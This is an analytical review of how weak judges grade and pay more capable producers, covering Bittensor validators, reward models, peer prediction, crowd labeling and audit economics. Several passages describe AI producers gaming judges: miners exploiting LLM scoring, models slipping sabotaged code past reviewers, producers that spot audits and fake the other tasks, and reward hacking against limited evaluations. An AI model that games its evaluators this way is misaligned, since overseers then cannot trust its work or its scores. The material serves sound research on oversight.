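# Weak Judges Paying Stronger Producers: Evidence from Validator Networks, Peer Prediction and Crowd Labeling

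## Background: judges who know less than the producers they pay

Some systems pay for work based on the verdict of a judge who could not have done the work. Online labor markets do this, and so do cryptocurrency networks that buy the output of AI models. AI companies do something similar when people or small models grade the answers of larger models. Bittensor, a network whose participants supply AI services and earn its own currency, TAO, was a clear example in 2023.

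Bittensor's *Code Walkthrough of Text Prompting Subnet* describes how participants called validators sent prompts to others called miners on the text subnet, the section of the network devoted to language models. A validator asked some miners to summarize a passage, others to write a question about the best summary, and others to answer the best question, continuing this way for nine prompts. The validator scored every response, kept a running average for each miner, and sent the averages to the blockchain, the shared ledger through which the network pays out new tokens.

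The scores came from a chain of small programs. OpenTensor Foundation's *Open Validators* (2023) lists diversity, relevance and human preference among the things they covered. To estimate human preference, validators ran a reward model, a neural network that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained to predict which of two answers a person would choose. Its base model has 304 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, according to Codesota's *DeBERTa-v3-large*. Miners could answer with models about twenty times as large, with around six billion parameters. OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* reports that the reward model picked the answer people preferred 61.57% of the time on one dataset, 71.47% on summaries and 69.25% on a set from the AI company Anthropic, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a fourth dataset, of synthetic answers, it was right 99.88%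 of the time, and the developers suspect that some surface pattern revealed the better answer.

The miner in this case is the *producer*, meaning whoever does work that someone else grades and pays for. Crowd workers and AI models can also be producers. The validator is the *judge*, meaning whoever grades the work. Learn Bittensor's *Validator* also uses the word "judge". The *capability gap* is how much better the producer is at the task than the judge. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, or the true quality of the work, knowable without relying on any judge's opinion. A *verifiable task* is one whose result somebody can check against ground truth, at once or later, at reasonable cost.

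People in the field use "ground truth" loosely. In the design that Bittensor's text subnet adopted in 2024, the validator writes a reference answer with the help of sources such as Wikipedia, and the miners whose answers most resemble it earn the most. Bittensor's *Walkthrough of Example Subnet* calls the reference the ground truth for that step. The reference is still one judge's well-researched opinion, and a miner with a better answer loses points for differing from it. The operators wrote in *Validation* that they made the change because answer quality is "tricky" to evaluate and miners often exploited direct scoring by a language model.

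Parameter counts are a poor measure of the capability gap. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, built judges with as few as 400 million parameters that rivaled models over 175 times larger at predicting preferences on reasoning and safety questions. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap by having language models compete as an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, the Houdini. They gave each an Elo rating, as used in chess. The expected chance that a Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), which is one half when the ratings are equal and one in eleven when the Houdini leads by 400 points.

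Greater general ability did not always make a model better at fooling a judge. Stronger models were hardly better than weak ones at misleading a debate judge. They were better at getting sabotaged code past a reviewer, but mainly because more of their sabotage worked at all. So the gap between producer and judge depends on the particular producer, judge and task.

AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods of supervising AI systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) credits the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, and lists the high cost of repeated human evaluation among the practical difficulties behind it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) suggests that occasional expert feedback might stretch limited monitoring time, but adds that people may be unable to tell whether a sufficiently intelligent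 system is deceiving them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses on supervising systems that could outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as finding protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The emphasis has thus shifted from judges who lack time toward judges who lack ability, though the term still covers both.

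### When checking is easier than producing

A weak judge can judge work well if checking it takes less work than doing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For a six-hundred-digit number, the search may take longer than anyone would wait, but the multiplication still takes an instant.

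Software offers a looser version of the same advantage. A programmer can spend a week writing a function, and a test suite (a set of inputs with known correct outputs) can check it in seconds. Macrocosmos, which runs Bittensor's first subnet, has moved that subnet toward work that can be checked by running it. Miners submit code for problems such as compressing matrices, the code runs in an isolated sandbox, and validators assign scores from the measured results. Feval's *Bittensor Subnet 47* describes another subnet, which separates "expensive exploration", in which miners improve shared models, from "bounded verification", in which validators reproduce the evidence.

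But a test suite covers only the cases that somebody thought of. In the code game that Engels and colleagues ran, the attacking model had to plant a bug in a program so that the program still passed all its original tests but gave a wrong output on an input the attacker chose. Some models succeeded. A task can therefore be only partly verifiable, and a producer who knows which part is checked can cut corners on the rest.

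Checking a long summary takes much of the work of writing one, because the judge has to read the original to know whether the summary leaves out something important. Research judgments are even harder to check. A judge may need the producer's expertise just to follow the case for one line of work over another, and it may take years to learn who was right, if that ever becomes clear.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured this contrast in *PoQ-Judge*. They trained three small judges, of about 10, 22 and 184 million parameters, to grade language model outputs without a reference answer, since a live network would have none. As a stand-in for ground truth, they used the word overlap between each output and a reference. The correlation between the judges' scores and this overlap reached 0.830 on question answering but fell to 0.199 on summaries. They attribute the low figure mainly to the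 overlap measure, because two good summaries of one article can share few words. If they are right, the figure is weak evidence against the judges. It still illustrates a recurring problem with weak judges, which is that their accuracy is hard to measure on tasks where quality is hard to judge.

The same group's earlier audit, *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026), found that some plausible dimensions of quality correlated negatively with the reference measure. One ready-made judge that Tian and colleagues tested, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, had a correlation of −0.363. A network that paid producers according to that score would tend to pay more for worse answers.

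### Four ways a judge can be weak

A judge can fall short of a producer in skill, in computing power, in information or in effort.

A judge lacks skill when it has all the relevant information and still cannot tell good work from bad. OpenAssistant's reward model received both answers in each pair and still chose the wrong one in more than a third of the pairs in one dataset. Higher pay for the validators running it would have raised that accuracy only if they had spent the money on a better model.

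Computing power is easier to buy. Installation notes from Opentensor (2024) specified at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory for validators on the text subnet, while the example command for miners loaded a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 35 gigabytes even when compressed. Validators also moved to a 70-billion-parameter model in May 2024, according to the list of posts in Macrocosmos' *Language Models*, and notes from Macrocosmos (2024) then gave 62 gigabytes as the minimum for both roles. The subnet later gave validators more time than miners. In the contest that Macrocosmos' *Apex deep researcher* describes, a validator has around three minutes to answer a prompt and a miner has 20 seconds, so the validator's answer ought to be better. This kind of remedy takes a lot of computing, because the judge does the work a second time. The May upgrade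 also left some problems unsolved. In October 2024, Macrocosmos conceded that the tasks its validators set were not effective at driving intelligence.

A judge may also lack information that the producer has. A worker who transcribes a recording knows which words were guesses, but the client sees only the finished transcript. Bittensor's reference-answer design is meant to give the judge more information than the producer. The validator keeps the clear version of the question and the reference answer, and sends miners a deliberately vague version of the question, written as if by an invented user.

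Other judges could tell good work from bad but do not examine it. Grading takes time and money, and a careless score may earn as much as a careful one. The extreme form on Bittensor is *weight copying*, in which a validator publishes other validators' scores as its own without evaluating any work.

The distinction matters because a lazy judge and an outmatched judge can give equally useless scores for different reasons. A bonus for accuracy, or a hidden question with a known answer, may get the lazy judge to work, but the outmatched judge was already trying. Extra judges also help more when the problem is carelessness, because averaging their scores cancels many of their mistakes if those mistakes are independent. Fifty copies of one reward model share the same blind spots, so a producer who gets past one copy can get past them all. It is therefore hard to compare results from networks, trials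 and experiments without first sorting them by the kind of weakness the judges had.

### Paying the producer and paying the judge

These systems pay both producers and judges, and each payment creates a risk. Producers are paid according to the judge's score, so they may learn to raise the score without improving the work. Judges may earn as much by guessing, copying or favoring a friend as by grading honestly. Solving one problem does not solve the other, because an honest judge may still be easy to fool and an expert judge may still have no reason to grade carefully.

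In *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulate a network that pays both producers and judges. Up to three small models judge each answer, grading it from 0 to 10. The producer receives αQ − βC, where Q is the average grade divided by 10, C is the producer's cost on a scale from 0 to 1 (measured by how slow its model is), and α and β are weights. A judge's pay has the same form, but Q is replaced by the judge's closeness to the other judges, calculated as 1 minus a tenth of the distance between its grade and the average.

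Suppose three judges grade a fluent but false answer 8, 8 and 2. The average is 6, so the producer collects 0.6α before costs. The two judges who missed the falsehood are 2 points from the average and score 0.8 for closeness, while the judge who caught it is 4 points away and scores 0.6. The rule rewards accuracy only when most judges are right, and most may well be wrong when the producer knows more than they do.

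### Where these arrangements exist

In a *validator network*, independent operators grade one another's machines for tokens. *Incentivizing Intelligence*, by Hu, Dawn and Shaabana, proposed Bittensor as a market in which AI systems put a value on other AI systems. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), by March 2026 Bittensor had 128 active subnets with up to 256 participants each, and its token, TAO, had a market value of $3.4 billion. Each subnet's new tokens are split between the miners who produce the work (41%), the validators who judge it (41%) and the subnet's owner (18%). According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a validator's pay depends on how closely its scores match those of the majority, with each validator weighted by its *stake*, the tokens it holds or that others have delegated to it.

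*Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules for cases where nobody has an answer key. The rules score a person's report by its statistical relation to other people's reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) traces the method to 2005 work by Miller and colleagues. It gives the intuition that an honest, informative answer helps predict other informed people's answers because it carries information about the world, which a random click doesn't. Designers look for rules that are *incentive compatible*, meaning that honest reporting is each participant's best strategy when the others are honest. Researchers have tried such rules on paid participants and, more recently, on language models.

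*Crowd labeling* is an older business with a simpler design. A requester, often a company or a research group, pays many online workers small sums to tag images, transcribe speech or rate text. The requester judges the work but usually doesn't know the right labels, which is why it is buying them. To check the work, requesters hide *gold questions*, tasks with known answers, among the ordinary ones. They also assign the same item to several workers, which makes the workers judges of one another.

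AI training has a similar structure, but the producer is a model and its reward is a score instead of money. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model that scores answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version in which the probability that a person prefers an answer with score a to one with score b is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), or about 73% when a is one point higher. Training then changes the producing model so that its answers score higher. OpenAssistant offered its reward model, the same one used as a judge in Bittensor's text subnet, for this kind of training. Developers also have language models grade other models' output directly, a practice called *LLM-as-a-judge*.

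### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical results show what self-interested participants would do under a payment rule if certain assumptions hold, so they are only as useful as those assumptions are realistic. The basic theorem that Qiu and colleagues use assumes that all participants and judges start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. They call this assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the theorem for large, varied groups.

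Trials with human participants test whether people behave as the theory predicts. The experimenter can choose questions with known answers and change one rule at a time, but the sums are usually small and participants have little time to look for loopholes. Producers in operating networks and labor markets have more time and can earn more money, so records from these settings show what producers do when gaming a score is worth real effort. Those records rarely include ground truth, and operators tend to change several things at once, so causes are harder to identify.

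Experiments with language models let researchers vary the capability gap deliberately while still knowing the correct answers. Bowman and colleagues proposed choosing tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models fail. The non-specialists then act as judges with the model's help, and the specialists provide the ground truth. Such experiments mainly provide evidence about skill and information. They provide much less evidence about effort, because a language model does not skip grading to save on running costs.

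Simulations should be interpreted more cautiously. Tian and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds on stored answers and grades. The results show how a payment rule would divide money among producers and judges whose behavior never changes, and the producers had no chance to learn what the judges liked.

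## Theory: when a fallible check deters a capable producer

Suppose a producer can do a task honestly or fake it, and faking saves an amount g. A judge audits each task with probability p. During an audit, it flags a fake with probability d and honest work with probability f. Each flag costs the producer F, perhaps as a fine, a lost deposit or lost future work.

Flags cost an honest producer pfF per task on average, and they cost a faker pdF. A producer who switches to faking saves g and loses an extra p(d − f)F, so honesty pays when

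p(d − f)F > g.

The judge's *discriminating power*, d − f, is the rate at which it flags bad work minus the rate at which it flags good work. The judge has to flag fakes more often than honest work, and the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the fakes it misses. It doesn't have to be able to do the task, or even to catch most fakes.

With g = 4, p = 0.05 and f = 0.1, a judge that catches 80% of the fakes it audits gives p(d − f) = 0.035, so the penalty must exceed about 114 to deter faking. If the judge catches only 20%, the penalty must exceed 800. If it catches 10%, the same rate at which it flags honest work, no penalty deters faking, because a larger penalty hurts honest producers and fakers equally.

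A large penalty also costs honest producers money. With the weaker judge and a penalty of 800, an honest producer loses an average of 4 per task to false flags, as much as faking would save. With the stronger judge and a penalty of 114, the average loss is 0.57. At the smallest penalty that deters faking, the loss equals gf/(d − f). This does not depend on p, so auditing more tasks does not reduce it. The buyer must raise pay to cover the loss, or honest producers will leave.

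A larger penalty also makes honest producers' income less predictable. In the model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the extra pay that a risk-averse worker needs grows with the variance of income. Making the penalty seven times as large multiplies the variance due to false flags by 49.

Keeping a tally of flags can help a weak judge. Suppose the judge who catches 20% of fakes audits 100 of a producer's 2,000 tasks. It will flag about 10 if the producer is honest and about 20 if the producer fakes everything. If the buyer penalizes only producers with 15 or more flags, it will penalize about 92% of constant fakers and 7% of honest producers. A single penalty of about 9,400 then deters constant faking, and honest producers lose about 0.34 per task instead of 4. But a producer who faked a quarter of its tasks would still earn slightly more than an honest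 one. The tally also works only if the judge's mistakes are independent, because a judge who cannot detect a certain kind of fake will miss it in every audit.

### Producers who recognize the audits

A capable producer may be able to tell some audits from ordinary work, for instance when the audits are gold questions that look slightly different. Assume that it recognizes a share r of them before starting, never mistakes an ordinary task for an audit, and gains no other advantage over the judge. It does honest work on the audits it recognizes and fakes everything else. It then saves g on all but a share pr of its tasks, and it risks a flag for faking only on a share p(1 − r). Honesty throughout pays when

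p(1 − r)(d − f)F > g(1 − pr).

With the same numbers as before, the necessary penalty rises quickly:

| Share of audits the producer recognizes | Penalty needed if the judge catches 80% of fakes | Penalty needed if the judge catches 20% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 800 |
| Half | 223 | 1,560 |
| Nine in ten | 1,091 | 7,640 |
| All | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough |

The judge can prevent this by waiting until the producer has submitted the work, then randomly choosing which tasks to audit. That is possible only where the judge can grade ordinary tasks, since gold questions have to be included before the work is submitted.

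Random selection doesn't stop a producer from predicting which fakes the judge will miss. If the judge catches 80% of fakes, a producer who can identify the other 20% in advance faces d = 0 on those tasks. The judge still flags honest work 10% of the time, so faking those tasks is more profitable than doing them honestly at any penalty. The relevant d is therefore the catch rate on the fakes this producer would choose to submit, which a test on randomly chosen bad work can greatly overstate.

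Penalties are also limited, because a producer cannot lose more than its deposit and the future earnings it would forfeit. Economists call this *limited liability*. An anonymous producer can also abandon its account and open another. If the most a producer can lose is 200, the judge in the example needs discriminating power above 0.4. A judge with discriminating power of 0.1 would have to audit more than a fifth of all tasks. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) suggests pairing occasional tests with penalties proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of a test, but these penalties soon reach the limit if tests are rare.

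Larger deposits allow larger penalties, but they tie up money. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, count the interest that participants forgo on their deposits as one of the costs of a secure system.

### The verifier's dilemma

The calculation so far takes the audit rate as given, but in many systems judges decide whether to check. Suppose a checker earns B for each fake it catches, each check costs it c, and false flags earn it nothing. If a share x of the work is fake, a check earns xdB on average, so checking is profitable only when x exceeds c/(dB).

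The cheating rate settles near c/(dB), because checkers look when cheating is more common than that, which makes it unprofitable, and stop looking when it is rarer, which makes it profitable again. With c = 1 and B = 50, the rate is 2.5% if checkers catch 80% of the fakes they examine and 10% if they catch 20%. A larger reward lowers the rate but never brings it to zero, because checkers have no reason to look if every producer is honest. Raising the producer's penalty F does not lower the rate, because checkers respond by looking less often, until producers are again indifferent between honesty and faking.

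Economists call this the inspection game. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named it the *verifier's dilemma* in blockchains, where computers race to add entries to the ledger and are supposed to check one another's entries for free. A participant who checks carefully falls behind. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the dilemma for a July 2015 split in Bitcoin's ledger that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

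Mamageishvili and Felten solved the game for rollups, systems that process transactions outside a blockchain and post the results to it. A posted result stands unless somebody challenges it. In their version, a checker who catches a false claim wins the claimant's deposit R, and a checker who misses one loses L. False claims then occur at a rate of c/(R + L). *opML* (2024) derives the same rate for a system that posts the outputs of machine learning models, and adds that a cheat who stays below that rate will never be caught, because no rational checker will check.

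The rate of false claims can be very low. In an example from Mamageishvili and Felten, a check costs one dollar, R is a million dollars, L is 100,000 dollars and a thief could take a billion. False claims then occur about 0.9 times in a million, and the checker checks 99.9% of the time. Adding checkers raises the rate of false claims slightly. With twelve sharing the reward, it is about 3.4 in a million, while the chance that at least one of them checks stays the same. But these figures depend on cheap and reliable checks. If checking a research report costs 100 dollars, catching a fake earns 1,000 dollars and the checker spots half the fakes, the same reasoning gives a cheating rate of 20%.

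Cheaper checks therefore help in direct proportion. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a protocol that verifies a language model's computation for about 1% of the cost of running it. The check shows that the producer ran the model it was paid to run, though the answer may still be poor.

No bounty or fine removes the problem entirely. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) proved that no payment rule has an equilibrium (an outcome in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone) where all producers are honest and all checkers always check. The proof assumes that checkers report only "success" or "fail", that honest work always passes, and that checking costs something. If every producer were honest, a checker could report "success" without looking and always be right. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reaches the same result for checks that sometimes miss cheating.

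Requiring checkers to stake their own money helps only if the stake is substantial. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) found that a checker with little or nothing at stake would rather guess and risk the penalty than pay for a real check. A checker who guesses flags honest and fake work at the same rate, so the guesses don't deter producers from submitting fake work.

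### Planted errors

An operator can plant errors in a share q of the work and pay J for each one caught, which can make checking worthwhile even if no producer ever cheats. Checking pays whenever qdJ > c, where d is the chance that the checker catches an error and c is the cost of a check. With one planted error per thousand tasks, a checker who never misses needs a prize of more than 1,000 times the cost of a check, and one who finds a fifth of the errors needs more than 5,000 times.

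Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a market for outsourced computing, around this idea. Each producer prepares a right answer and a wrong one and commits to both in sealed form. A random draw then decides which one it must submit, which is the wrong one in about one task in a thousand. Checkers who object to a planted error share a jackpot, and the customer still receives the right answer. Customers would pay a tax to fund the jackpots, which the designers put at 5 to 50 times the cost of the task.

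When a checker objects and the error was not planted, the producer and checker play what Truebit calls a verification game. They compare records of the computation at intervals, find the first interval where they disagree, and repeat the comparison within it. If each round halves the interval, about 20 rounds reduce a dispute over a million steps to a single step. The computers of Ethereum, the blockchain on which Truebit runs, then carry out that step to determine who is right. A judge with little computing power can therefore rule correctly on a computation far too large for it to repeat.

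Truebit relies on Ethereum getting the small steps right and on participants acting for profit. The task must also be deterministic, with one correct answer that anyone can reach by following the same steps. No fixed steps lead to a single correct summary of an article, so Truebit can't narrow down a dispute over a summary this way.

Checkers must also be unable to predict planted errors or tell them from ordinary work. In Teutsch and Reitwießner's design, a producer who reveals its random numbers early shows checkers that no jackpot is available for that task, so they stop looking and a false answer can get through. Their fix was to discard that producer's answers, draw a new producer by lottery, destroy half of the first producer's deposit and give the other half to whoever reported the leak.

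Checkers may not do their job even when the secret is well kept. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) points out that checkers in the original design could always do nothing, and might be tempted to. Its proposal drops jackpots and planted errors and has several producers solve the same task, so that each one has to submit an answer.

Planted errors can also make outmatched judges look better than they are. If the operator can plant only mistakes it understands, checkers will learn to find those. A more capable producer can submit subtler ones, and the checkers' success with planted errors will then overstate d.

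### Planted flags without a trusted grader

In Truebit, Ethereum settles each dispute and so establishes who was right. Where nobody can settle disputes, the operator has to pay checkers without knowing whether their reports are true. Zhao and colleagues combined planted marks ("flags") with peer prediction, so that each checker's pay depends on how its report compares with the others'.

Flags are needed because, when almost all work is honest, checkers can nearly always agree by reporting "success" without looking, so their agreement means little. Suppose that 10% of items carry a flag that anyone who checks will see, and that a check costs 1. Two checkers examine the same item, and each receives 2 if their reports match and loses 20 if they differ. If both check honestly, each earns 1 after costs. A checker who reports "no flag" without looking matches an honest checker 90% of the time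 and loses an average of 0.2 per item.

Zhao and colleagues studied a general version of this setting, in which checkers sometimes miss flags and producers occasionally cheat. They proved that if cheating is rare enough, payments can be set so that a checker makes money by checking and reporting truthfully and loses money by any other fixed strategy, given that the others are honest. The result also tolerates a share of rogue checkers equal to the safety margin (the least that honesty gains or any other strategy loses) divided by twice the largest payment. In the example above, that is one rogue among 201 checkers, although more frequent flags or larger payments would raise the number.

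The proof has limits that matter for weak judges. It assumes that the operator knows how often checkers detect each kind of flag, and that their observations are independent given the true state of the work. If all the checkers run the same model, the second assumption fails, and the rule will pay them for agreeing on a fake that they all miss. Checkers can also profit by pooling their observations before reporting, a problem that Zhao and colleagues leave open. The producer in their model cannot influence what checkers see. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) instead assumes that participants' signals can be manipulated, which is closer to the situation of a judge reading an answer written to win approval.

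### Effort that the judge does not measure

Short of outright faking, a producer can work hard and honestly but put its effort into what the judge checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyzed workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. A bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. Their leading example is paying teachers based on students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test.

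An answer that should be both correct and persuasive presents the same problem. Suppose a producer divides 100 units of effort between the two, each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the buyer values correctness three times as much as persuasiveness. The buyer would want 90 units spent on correctness and 10 on persuasiveness, but the judge can perceive only persuasiveness.

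*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI models and gives a formula for such cases. The producer values a measured quality at λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one at (1 − λ)w, where w is the quality's worth to the buyer, r is the reward the judge's score attaches to it, and λ is how much the score, rather than the buyer's real goals, drives the producer's behavior. With r = 1 and λ = 0.8, effort on correctness falls from 90 units to 26, and the answer is worth 24% less to the buyer. With λ = 0.95, effort falls to 2 units and the answer is worth 55% less.

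Wang and Huang prove that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than the buyer would want, and usually gets less. They conclude that this distortion is inevitable for any AI model trained against a limited evaluation. Their proof does not show that the distortion is large. Their model fixes total effort, so a score can only shift effort from one quality to another, whereas in practice it may also lead the producer to work more. The model also assumes that each quality takes its own separate effort. But if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, some of the work that makes an answer persuasive will also make it correct.

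A second result concerns AI models that use tools. If each tool and each pair of tools needs its own check, 10 tools need 55 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. A developer who adds only one check per tool would cover 18% of what needs checking with 10 tools and 2% with 100. These percentages treat every check as equally important, so a developer who started with the important ones would cover more of what matters.

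Conversely, measuring only correctness can make work less clear. *Prover-verifier games improve* (2024) reports that training a language model only to get the right answers to grade-school math problems can make its written solutions harder to follow.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer three remedies that don't require a better judge. The first is a fixed wage, which can be the best contract even when part of the job can be measured well, provided the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus. The second is to restrict activities that compete for the worker's effort. A buyer who can't measure correctness can limit an answer's length or require a plain format, so that extra effort on persuasion earns less. The third is to split the job by how easily each part can be measured. One producer might be paid by results to collect quotations, which the judge can compare with their sources, while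 another is paid a flat fee to write the argument.

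## Theory: paying judges when there is no answer key

Audits and planted errors require somebody who knows the right verdict on at least a few items. If nobody does, an operator can compare a judge's verdict only with other judges' verdicts. The simplest payment scheme based on this comparison is to pay judges for agreeing with one another.

### Paying for agreement

Suppose that 90% of the work is good. A judge who examines an item sees its true quality 80% of the time and the opposite 20%, and judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges examine the same item without communicating, and each earns 1 if their verdicts match.

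A judge who sees "bad" earns more on average by reporting "good". Judges mistakenly see "bad" on a good item in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2) and correctly see "bad" on a bad item in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). An item that looks bad is therefore still good with probability 18/26, or about 69%. The second judge sees "good" with probability 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2, or about 61.5%. The judge who saw "bad" therefore earns an average of 0.615 by reporting "good" and 0.385 by reporting "bad".

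| What a judge sees | Chance that an honest second judge says "good" | Chance that an honest second judge says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| "Bad" | 61.5% | 38.5% |

When most work is good, paying judges for agreement makes honesty their best reply only if their accuracy is higher than the share of good work. Judges who are right only 60% of the time therefore have a reason to report bad work as good once more than 60% of the work is good. Raising the payment doesn't help, because it increases the rewards for lying and for honesty in the same proportion.

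*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience with this seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a buyer paid for agreeing with others will not report the bad experience.

If every judge says "good" without looking, each earns 1 on every item, compared with 0.68 when all are honest. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, a stable outcome in which the reports carry no information about the quality of the work. No judge can earn more by being the only honest one.

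One repair is to pay more for agreeing on a rare verdict. The *peer truth serum* divides the payment for a match by how often judges give that verdict. Honest judges say "bad" 26% of the time, so a match on "bad" earns 1/0.26, or 3.85, and a match on "good" earns 1.35. A judge who sees "bad" now expects 1.48 from honesty and 0.83 from lying. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains that this rule needs a weaker assumption than plain agreement pay. The second judge only has to be more likely to see "bad" when the first sees "bad" (38.5% here) than when the first sees "good" (21.6%). Plain agreement pay requires a judge who sees "bad" to think that the second judge probably saw "bad" too.

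### Scoring a verdict as a prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, whose method gave peer prediction its name, treat each verdict as a forecast of somebody else's verdict. The judge reports only "good" or "bad". The operator then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each verdict from a second judge, the reference judge, has become, which gives one row of the table above. When the reference judge's verdict v arrives, the first judge receives

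ln g(v | a),

where a is the first judge's report and g(v | a) is the probability that the operator calculated for v given that report.

The logarithm is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by giving the probabilities it really believes. A judge who saw "bad" believes the probabilities in the second row of the table, and the operator uses that row when the judge reports "bad". That judge earns an average of −0.67 by reporting "bad" and −0.74 by reporting "good". A judge who saw "good" earns an average of −0.52 by reporting "good" and −0.59 by reporting "bad". The scores are negative, but the operator can add a constant to every payment without changing the incentives.

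Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly the best reply when the reference judge is honest. The judges don't need to do any mathematics if they trust the operator to do the updating. But the operator has to know the share of good work and the judges' accuracy, and the judges have to agree with the operator's figures. Suppose the operator wrongly believes that only half the work is good. A judge who sees "bad" and knows the true share would then expect −0.85 from honesty and −0.68 from lying, so the method would reward the same lie that agreement pay rewards. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings, or asking judges for their expectations before they see the item.

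The method can also pay for effort. When the other judges are honest, a judge who reports "good" on every item without looking averages a score of −0.578, compared with −0.560 for one who looks. If examining an item costs 1, the operator must multiply all scores by at least 53 to make looking worthwhile. For judges who are right only 60% of the time, the multiplier is about 5,300, because their verdicts barely help predict the reference judge's. Such shirking does happen. Miller and colleagues report that staff at Slashdot, a news site where moderators earned "karma" points, noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments.

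Larger payments also make the uninformative equilibrium more attractive. If all judges always say "good", each scores −0.24 per item, compared with −0.56 for honest judging. With a multiplier of 53, each gains about 17 more per item and avoids the effort of looking. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that, with two judges, one task and two possible verdicts, any rule that collects only verdicts and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

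### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed a rule that doesn't require the operator to know anything about the share of good work or the judges' accuracy. It asks each judge for a verdict and for a forecast of how many other judges will give each verdict. *creating truth telling* (2016) summarizes the idea as rewarding answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the judges collectively predicted. A judge who gives verdict v receives

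ln(x_v / y_v) + α Σ_k x_k ln(p_k / x_k).

Here x_k is the share of judges who give verdict k, y_k is the geometric mean of all the judges' forecasts for k, and p_k is this judge's own forecast. The first part rewards verdicts that are more common than the judges forecast. The second part, weighted by α, rewards accurate forecasts.

With the same numbers as before and a very large group of honest judges, 80% of the judges say "bad" when the item is bad. On average they forecast that only about 34% will, because they know most items are good. Saying "bad" then scores ln(0.80/0.34), or about 0.85. When the item is good, 20% say "bad" and the average forecast is 24%, so saying "bad" scores −0.19. A judge who sees "bad" thinks the item is good with probability 69%, so the expected score for reporting "bad" is 0.69 × (−0.19) + 0.31 × 0.85, or 0.13. The expected score for reporting "good" is −0.31,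 so the judge does better to report "bad" even while believing that the item is probably good.

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof assumes that all judges start with the same beliefs and that each item has an unlimited number of judges. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, object that a requester who pays for every report cannot afford that many judges. A later version, the robust Bayesian truth serum, works with small groups. It takes a second judge's forecast, shifts it up or down according to the first judge's verdict, and pays the first judge according to how well the shifted forecast predicts a third judge's verdict. But Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that judges can earn the highest possible reward under this version by all giving the same verdict without looking at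 the item.

Shnayder and colleagues expect rules that collect only verdicts to be adopted more often than rules that also ask for forecasts, because forecasts make forms cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities.

### Comparing agreement across tasks

Judges usually grade many items, and Dasgupta and Ghosh used this to tell informed agreement from blind agreement. Two judges grade one item in common and at least one other item each. Their pay for the common item is

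(1 if their verdicts on the common item match, otherwise 0) − (1 if their verdicts on two different items match, otherwise 0).

Judges who always say "good" match on the common item, but they also match across different items, so they earn 0. Honest judges with 80% accuracy match on the common item with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Across different items they match with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or 0.6152, because each says "good" 74% of the time. The difference is 0.0648. In general, honest judges earn an average of

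2π(1 − π)(2q − 1)²

per common item, where π is the share of good work and q is the judges' accuracy.

The subtraction also removes a judge's incentive to hide a bad verdict. Each report counts once toward the match and once toward the deduction. When a judge sees "bad", the chance that the other judge says "bad" rises from its usual 26% to 38.5%, so reporting "bad" earns 0.385 − 0.26, or about 0.125. The chance that the other judge says "good" falls from 74% to 61.5%, so reporting "good" earns 0.615 − 0.74, or about −0.125.

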